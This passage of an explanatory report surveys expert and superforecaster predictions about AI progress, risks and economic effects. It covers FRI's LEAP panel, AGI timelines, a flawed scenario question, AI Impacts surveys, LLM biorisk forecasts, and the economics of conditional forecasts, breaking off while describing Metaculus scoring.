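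Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, they wrote 1.7 million words, of which more than 460,000 came from experts. FRI's summary of each wave compares the reasons given by people with high and low forecasts. For example, panelists who expected a large government to block the release of an AI system early pointed to new powers under the European Union's AI Act, while those who expected it late thought companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous systems.

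FRI has also used written answers to produce new questions. It asked panelists to list the cognitive limitations of AI, then turned the most common replies into a forecasting question for the next wave. It later plans to look for "schools of thought" by grouping panelists whose forecasts are similar across many questions and reading each group's explanations. That could be more informative than dividing people by profession, although the reasons people write down are not always the ones behind their forecasts.

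### Forecasts from 2025

The first three waves covered AI progress in general, science, and adoption. The table shows median expert forecasts for 2030.

| Quantity | Recent level | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles | 0.27% | 20% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
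| Annual private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

The experts expected large changes within five years. Even their cautious forecasts were well above the starting point, with the median expert giving a 75% chance that AI would assist with at least 9% of work hours.

The work-hours question also shows how much a baseline can matter. FRI had told panelists that the current level was 2%, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and FRI now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. Forecasters who thought they were predicting a ninefold rise appear in the results to have predicted a rise of just over fourfold. Some might have given higher forecasts if they had seen the later figure.

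Wave 4, in November and December 2025, asked about AI research and AI companies. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from 36 in 2024, in line with the International Energy Agency's projections. The median expert also expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, by publication, an AI model had already reached the level experts predicted for 2030 on a benchmark of hard programming problems.

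### When AGI might arrive

In wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked for the first time when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then gave the likely year, assuming this happens.

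The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert put the probability at 80% and the median year at 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

People can easily omit the condition when they quote the dates. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and, by the same arithmetic, about 20% by 2039. The implied chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s, assuming it rises steadily between the dates they gave. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

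The AGI question was new, so the answers cannot show whether people had changed their minds. FRI did repeat a question from the first wave (summer 2025) about AI's effect on society by 2040. The question uses Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards are level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is level 8 (of the century) and agriculture is level 9 (of the millennium). Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

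| Average expected level for AI in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The table covers only people who answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the rise. Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, and their most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

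Forecasts changed modestly overall. The chance that experts gave to level 9 or higher rose from 32% to 35%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Two surveys of different people would not have shown that individuals were revising their forecasts in both directions.

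### Harms and benefits

Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about disasters of different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, was equally likely to come before or after 2035. They most often imagined AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

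The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked experts about a catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
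|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates from this wave as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, but does not name either scenario.

FRI describes the difference between the rows as roughly a fivefold increase in risk. The increase shouldn't all be attributed to speed, because a panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation. But in their explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that speed itself adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

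The two answers for 2100 are similar to the XPT's medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Different assumptions about the speed of AI progress probably explain only part of the earlier gap between the two groups, because they disagreed more about what advanced AI would do than about when it would arrive.

Experts also attributed a larger share of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI under rapid progress (a median of about two-thirds) than under slow progress (about 30%). Some panelists thought AI would become so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were also large.

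Experts also forecast more political and criminal harm under rapid progress. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were forecast to reach $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

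Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, covered the benefits of AI and appears to be the latest wave with published results as of early October 2026. The median expert forecast 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. With rapid progress, US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 instead of 85, and growth in advanced economies would reach 5% a year by 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades. FRI has examined economic effects in more detail in a separate study of economists.

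In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists doubted that AI progress would make people much happier. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most groups expected it to be only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progressed. Several panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic had barely changed the average.

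### Uncertainty within and between experts

A median does not show how uncertain each expert is or how much experts disagree. One expert may be unsure whether AI will assist with 9% or 30% of work hours, while two others may be fairly sure of different answers. Because LEAP collects several points on each person's range, FRI can estimate how much uncertainty and disagreement each contribute to the spread of forecasts. In the first three waves, uncertainty within forecasters accounted for 49% of the total variation in expert forecasts and disagreement between forecasters for 51%.

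The standard way to split variation is to pool everyone's probability distributions into one. The variance of the pool, which measures its spread as an average squared distance from the mean, equals the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' means

Suppose one forecaster expects 10% and another 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average variance within forecasters is 5² = 25. Each forecaster's mean is 5 percentage points from the pooled mean of 15%, so the variance between forecasters is also 25, and the total is 50. The standard deviation of the pooled distribution is the square root of 50, about 7.1 percentage points. FRI has only a few points from each person's distribution, so its estimate also depends on assumptions about the rest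 of the distribution.

Because the split is even, the variance would halve if the two forecasters in the example settled their dispute and both moved to 15%, but the standard deviation would fall only from 7.1 points to 5. Identifying the most trustworthy experts would have a similarly limited effect. A government that picked the right adviser would still have to plan for a wide range of outcomes, because the adviser would be unsure too.

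The split is also a reason to read FRI's charts of expert opinion carefully. They often show the range of the experts' middle forecasts, which leaves out each expert's own uncertainty and so makes the future look more predictable than the experts think it is. People also commonly give ranges that are too narrow. If LEAP's experts do, the 49% understates how uncertain they should be.

Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. FRI compared every pair of the four expert groups on questions about progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 above 81%, while another quarter put it below 30%. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had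 been solved when FRI asked.

### Superforecasters, the public and company leaders

In the first three waves, superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of comparisons. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons. By 2026, superforecasters were predicting more progress than experts on several headline questions.

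| Median forecast | Year asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

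This differs from the XPT, in which superforecasters were far less worried about AI than experts and expected advanced AI later. Three years of progress may have changed their minds, but the difference may also come from how the experts were selected. FRI chose LEAP's members for prominence in AI, economics or policy, whereas many of the XPT's experts had volunteered because they already worked on existential risk. The two studies are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

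In wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The widest gap was between the panel and the leaders of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He later said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In 2025 LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by past trends.

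Murphy and colleagues summarise the company leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a later range. In August 2025 he predicted AI with all human cognitive abilities in five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. That is still earlier than the panel's median of 2050. Company leaders have an interest in raising money and attracting staff, and nobody scores their forecasts. They also see unreleased systems that most of the panel cannot. The panel's industry members gave similar answers to the other members, but few of them worked at the leading companies.

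### The scenario question

FRI based one of its comparisons with company leaders on a result it had misreported. When FRI first published the white paper in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario and a 28% chance that it would best match a "slow" one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

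FRI asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios ("slow", "moderate" and "rapid") as the best match for AI progress. It averaged the predicted percentages and reported the averages as the scenarios' probabilities, although panelists had not given those probabilities themselves.

Yarrow Bouchard, an EA Forum user, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal then described it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The post distinguishes three questions that FRI and its readers had conflated: how likely progress is to be rapid, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. Even a perfect reasoner would usually give a different answer to each.

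A panelist might put the chance of rapid progress at 23% and think the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely if it is not. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" would then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, even though she puts the chance of rapid progress at only 23%.

In titotal's example, the forecaster expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. FRI scored answers by squared error, so her best answer for the share choosing "rapid" is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances. That is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel (titotal's own figure is 35%). If FRI had used absolute error, her best answer would have been the more likely outcome, 13 people, or 23%.

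The published figure reveals little about how likely panelists think rapid progress is. A panelist who shared the expectations just described and answered 23% would think rapid progress had almost no chance, since she would expect 23% of the panel to choose it even if it didn't happen. A panelist who expected 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened, and 5% otherwise, would also answer 23% if she thought the chance was 20%. One who misread the question and gave her own probability would think the chance was 23%.

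Some people misread the question about the scenarios, as David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said on the forum. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and its ending did not restate what panelists had to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people had misunderstood it.

By early December, FRI had corrected the white paper and its forum post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger and his colleague Connacher Murphy defended the design, arguing that nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid", but FRI can score forecasts of the panel's later vote. Karger added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say.

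In titotal's view, one answer cannot separate a person's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will judge it correctly, or that the panel will answer at random. The proposed remedy is to ask first for the person's own probability, without scoring it, and then ask one or two questions about the panel that can be scored.

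Karger objected to calling the error important, because each of the white paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair to the paper as a whole. For instance, the wave 8 answers on AGI also show that experts expected slower progress than the company leaders did. But the scenario question was one of only a few, out of 18, about AI progress in general, and it produced the kind of number that people quote. The wording change corrected the description, but it did not show what panelists believed.

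FRI's AGI question in wave 8 avoids part of the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, and FRI reports a probability. But the question still concerns the panel's agreement rather than the arrival of AGI, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2050.

The correction did not address another of Bouchard's objections, that presenting the "slow" scenario as the slowest option might lead panelists to treat the substantial progress it describes as a minimum. The scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. One of the white paper's authors replied that the question asked only for the best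 match, which covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The conditional forecasts in waves 9 and 10 use the same labels, so a 2% risk under "slow" progress is not an estimate of the risk if AI stops advancing.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

Before LEAP, the main source of expert forecasts was a series of surveys by AI Impacts. For each survey, it contacts a new sample of people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and in journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. SFF has supported the organisation since 2019, but it is unclear which donors paid for the surveys.

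Respondents to the surveys estimate when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Experts answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published their answers in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median answer from each survey.

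| Survey | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest change, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some of it could reflect who answered, because the samples, though large, differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and calls it the largest of its kind. In 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. LEAP has far fewer computer scientists, but it can follow each of them over time.

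The wording of a question changes the forecast dates far more than a year of news does. In the 2024 survey, the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. The gap is hard to explain because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every task in any job. The researchers were unsure of the reason but thought the different definitions and phrasing might contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that the samples may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

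LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows the system to cost several times as much as a person, so LEAP's AGI should arrive before AI Impacts' machine intelligence. Yet LEAP's median of 2050 is eight years later, although its panelists answered more than a year after AI Impacts' researchers and had seen more recent progress. The projects also differ in their samples, in whether the panel must agree, and in whether the forecast assumes arrival before 2100. Whether someone quotes 2042, 2050 or 2098 as "what experts think" depends mostly on which question they choose.

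AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. LEAP's catastrophe question counts only deaths, so it would exclude a bloodless takeover but include a disaster that most people survive.

The 2024 answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio adds that the researchers thought staff at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. LEAP usually publishes within a couple of months. It searches for staff at these companies directly but has trouble getting them to answer.

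## Conditional forecasts of biological risk and economic change

A forecast of a 2% chance of catastrophe gives a government little to act on because it combines guesses about how capable AI will become, what companies will do with it and how governments will respond. An official deciding whether to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA needs to know how much the risk would increase if AI became good at virology, and how much of that increase the checks would prevent. A finance ministry has to prepare for both fast and slow AI progress, even if it thinks one is more likely.

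FRI built two studies around conditional forecasts of this kind, one on epidemics and one on the US economy. LEAP later used the same approach for catastrophic risk.

### Language models and human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* calls it the largest study so far of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of bioweapons. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming that LLMs had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. They also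 estimated how safeguards would change the risk.

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if LLMs had these abilities. If the 0.3% is an overall forecast for 2028, someone who gave both answers must have thought the abilities had at most a 20% chance of existing by then, because 20% of 1.5% accounts for the full 0.3%. If that chance were 10%, the risk without the abilities would be about 0.17%.

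Leading models were already outscoring expert virologists on the test in 2025, sooner than participants had forecast that LLMs would match them. Participants could be wrong about the timing and still be right that the risk would be 1.5% if the conditions were met. Anyone who trusted that conditional estimate should have raised their overall forecast after the 2025 results, but not all the way to 1.5%, because that figure assumed several abilities together.

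### A laboratory trial

Experts disagree about how much the knowledge measured by a written test helps a beginner who has never handled cells. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial on this question. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and a stocked laboratory to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards switched off.

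In the internet group, five of 76 participants (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with four of the 77 (5.2%) who also had LLMs. The trial found no sign that LLMs helped with the full set of tasks, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% to succeed with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs. The virologists expected 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

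The same people forecast the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasts also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial's results, so the results may not fully explain the convergence.

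Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group succeeded. It rose to 0.7% if 25% did, against 5% with the internet alone, and to 1.3% if 50% did. By these estimates, a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk. The forecasters expected smaller gains, with a median predicted success rate for the LLM group of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

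These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier study. Models had passed the virology test by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3%. The second survey also used a broader definition, covering any deliberate or accidental outbreak that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised estimates. The estimates may differ partly because different people answered, or because the 1.5% assumed other abilities that models still lacked. But people also misjudge how they will react to news, as some participants in FRI's debate on AI risk did. The fivefold increase is best treated as a prediction by experts in early 2025 of what they would believe, and it needs checking against what forecasters believe once the condition holds.

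### Three speeds of AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Open Philanthropy funded the work. Respondents each spent about eight hours on the survey. They were paid for their time and could win prizes for good explanations, but not for accuracy.

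The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and the final sample was 121, or about one in 40. The economists who agreed to take part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. Only two respondents came from the study's category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

Each person forecast the economy three times over, under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios are versions of the ones LEAP uses:

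- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, but people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all programming jobs that take up to five days, and runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells. Robotaxis can go wherever a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI can outdo the best human workers. A robot can wash the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing while it works.

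The scenarios describe what AI can do at least as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. They do not specify whether firms use it, so respondents had to judge that for themselves.

Karger and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts chose most often at the end of 2030. This avoids the confusion in LEAP's original question, which asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Respondents first saw LEAP's average answers (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid), which may have influenced them. The table gives the average probabilities, with the two groups of AI professionals combined as "AI experts".

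| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists' views of AI progress were close to those of people who work on AI. When LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the longer survey. The difference could reflect a few more months of AI progress or a different set of economists.

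### Growth, productivity and work

The next table shows the economists' median forecasts. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Outcome | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
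| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Yearly productivity growth, 2025–2029 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Yearly productivity growth, 2045–2049 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

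Growth averaged about 2.4% a year in the five years before the survey, and 62.6% of adults were in the labour force at the start of 2025. Even if machines outperformed people at most mental and physical work, the median economist expected growth no faster than in the boom after the Second World War. Unemployment hardly changes in these forecasts because the official rate excludes anyone who has stopped looking for work, so most of the expected fall in employment appears in the participation rate.

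Assuming rapid AI progress, AI experts gave a median forecast of 5.3% annual economic growth in 2045–2049, compared with 4.5% for the public and 4.0% for superforecasters. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

Economists attributed their caution mainly to slow adoption, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's charts of past growth may also have pulled people's forecasts towards historical rates.

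The economists were also more worried than their median forecasts suggest. When the researchers pooled the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid AI progress, about a seventh of the probability was on a labor force participation rate below 45%. A rate that low would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

The scenarios differ only in what AI can do by 2030, which makes the forecasts for 2050 harder to interpret. A respondent may expect very powerful AI by 2040 despite slow progress until 2030. Her forecasts for 2050 would then be similar in every scenario, even if she expected powerful AI to transform the economy.

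### Adding the scenarios back together

A person's scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts imply an overall forecast. For an average such as expected growth, she multiplies the forecast for each scenario by its probability and adds the results. The economists' average probabilities and median forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 give:

| Scenario | Probability | Growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
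| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.77 points |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 1.23 points |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 0.46 points |
| Total | 100% | | 2.47% |

The economists' direct answer was 2.5%, almost exactly the same. Rapid progress adds little to the total because they thought it unlikely, so they could forecast modest growth overall and still expect much faster growth if rapid progress happened. For participation in 2050, the same calculation gives 57.6%, and their direct answer was 58.3%.

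The match is worse for AI experts. Their answers for 2045–2049 imply growth of about 3.7% a year, but their median direct forecast was 3.0%. This does not prove that any individual expert was inconsistent, because the sum only has to work for each person's own expected values. It can fail for group medians, particularly when a few people expect explosive growth.

Some of the agreement also comes from data cleaning. A person's overall forecast has to lie between their highest and lowest conditional forecasts. The researchers invited experts and superforecasters who broke this rule to revise their answers, and dropped the answers of those who did not. For growth to 2030, they dropped three of the 69 economists. They did not ask the public to revise their answers, and dropped 106 of the 401 respondents. Many people evidently find it hard to keep conditional and overall forecasts consistent,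 which is a reason to check answers before using them for policy.

### Disagreement about progress and about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree on the economics of AI and disagree about how capable it will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variation in forecasts into four parts, separating the uncertainty each person expressed from disagreement between people. FRI had done much the same with LEAP. The table gives the results for economists.

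| Source of variation | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

By this measure, about 98% of the disagreement about growth (16.1 out of 16.4) is about AI's effects, and only 2% is about how fast AI will progress. The second share is small because economists' overall growth forecasts depend little on how likely they think rapid progress is. The middle half of economists put that probability between 7% and 20%. The variance figures imply that expected growth is about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, so moving from 7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only about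 0.13 points. Forecasts of growth under rapid progress varied much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

However, the method understates disagreement about progress. The researchers had asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they merged slow and moderate into one category. Two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore count as disagreeing about its effects. Economists disagreed more about slow versus moderate progress than about rapid progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from the merged category.

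Disagreement about AI progress probably matters more than the 2% figure implies, but a rough calculation suggests that it still matters less than disagreement about the effects of that progress. Raising someone's probability of slow progress from 17% to 60%, and reducing their probability of moderate progress to match, lowers expected growth by about 0.26 percentage points, while the middle half of overall growth forecasts spans one percentage point. Economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability than the median also forecast only slightly higher overall growth, 2.6% against 2.2%.

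Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may imagine different worlds for the same scenario. Those who departed from the written scenarios usually imagined faster progress in software and slower progress in robots. The researchers think this had a limited effect because most of these people departed in the same direction.

More than three-quarters of the variation in growth forecasts came from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario. This is the largest entry in the table and may matter most to policymakers, because even a perfect forecast of AI progress would leave most of that variation in place.

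### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A conditional forecast describes the world in which a condition holds, including everything else that tends to come with it, while a causal forecast describes only what the condition itself changes. Conditional forecasts for AI scenarios can therefore mislead if read as causal, as can forecasts of Covid deaths under a mask mandate.

A financial crisis in 2027 that cut off investment in AI would slow both AI progress and economic growth. Respondents who had such a crisis in mind would forecast low growth under slow progress, which would make AI appear to add more to growth than it does. The crisis would also push some people out of the labour force, which would make AI appear to displace fewer workers than it does.

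Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would eliminate 10 million jobs by 2050 under rapid progress. The economists' forecasts imply that labor force participation would fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% under rapid progress and to 59.2% under slow progress. The researchers attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. Applied to about 270 million adults, it comes to 11 million people, which they round down. In a footnote, they warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too, and that the gap is not a cleanly identified causal effect. The paper's abstract attributes the lost jobs to AI without that warning.

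An ordinary conditional forecast is enough for a ministry preparing its budget for rapid AI progress, because the ministry wants to know everything likely to accompany that progress. If it is deciding whether to speed AI up, slow it down or introduce a new benefit, it needs to know the causal effect of that choice.

The researchers asked directly about the causal effects of policies. Respondents estimated how much each of six proposals would change economic growth and labor force participation compared with adopting none of them. They had to ignore the political and other conditions under which a government might adopt each proposal. This wording matters for a policy such as a universal basic income, which some respondents thought rapid AI progress would make inevitable. If the researchers had asked about participation in a future with a basic income, respondents might have forecast a collapse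 caused by AI rather than by the policy.

When the questions were worded causally, the median economist expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower labor force participation in 2030 by two percentage points. The median economist expected a guaranteed job for anyone who wanted one to raise participation by one point overall, or by two under rapid progress, and expected neither policy to affect growth.

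People asked to hold everything else equal may not be able to do so. Their estimates are also harder to score than ordinary conditional forecasts, because nobody will see the same economy with and without the policy. Active Site avoided this problem in its study of laboratory skills by randomly choosing which novices could use LLMs, but researchers cannot randomly assign the speed of AI progress.

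## Metaculus and other open forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a forecasting website founded in 2015, lets anyone sign up and answer as many or as few questions as they like, whereas FRI chose the participants in its studies. Its founders include the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technologies such as AI.

Any user can propose a question, but moderators edit the wording and choose which ones to publish. On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster gives a probability. If the answer is a date or a quantity, forecasters draw a curve that spreads probability over the possible answers. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes.

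Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The weighting keeps the figure responsive to news after many users have stopped updating, but it also means that a burst of new forecasters can move the figure even if nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus hides the figure when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't sway later ones.

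Metaculus staff decide how each question resolves. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but its wording didn't allow for them. Neither result affects anyone's score. For the few questions that Metaculus thinks could matter most, it names a person or panel in advance to decide.

### Rewards for early accuracy

Scores on Metaculus depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the rule that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed for existential risk. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* describes two versions. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question it works out as

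score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

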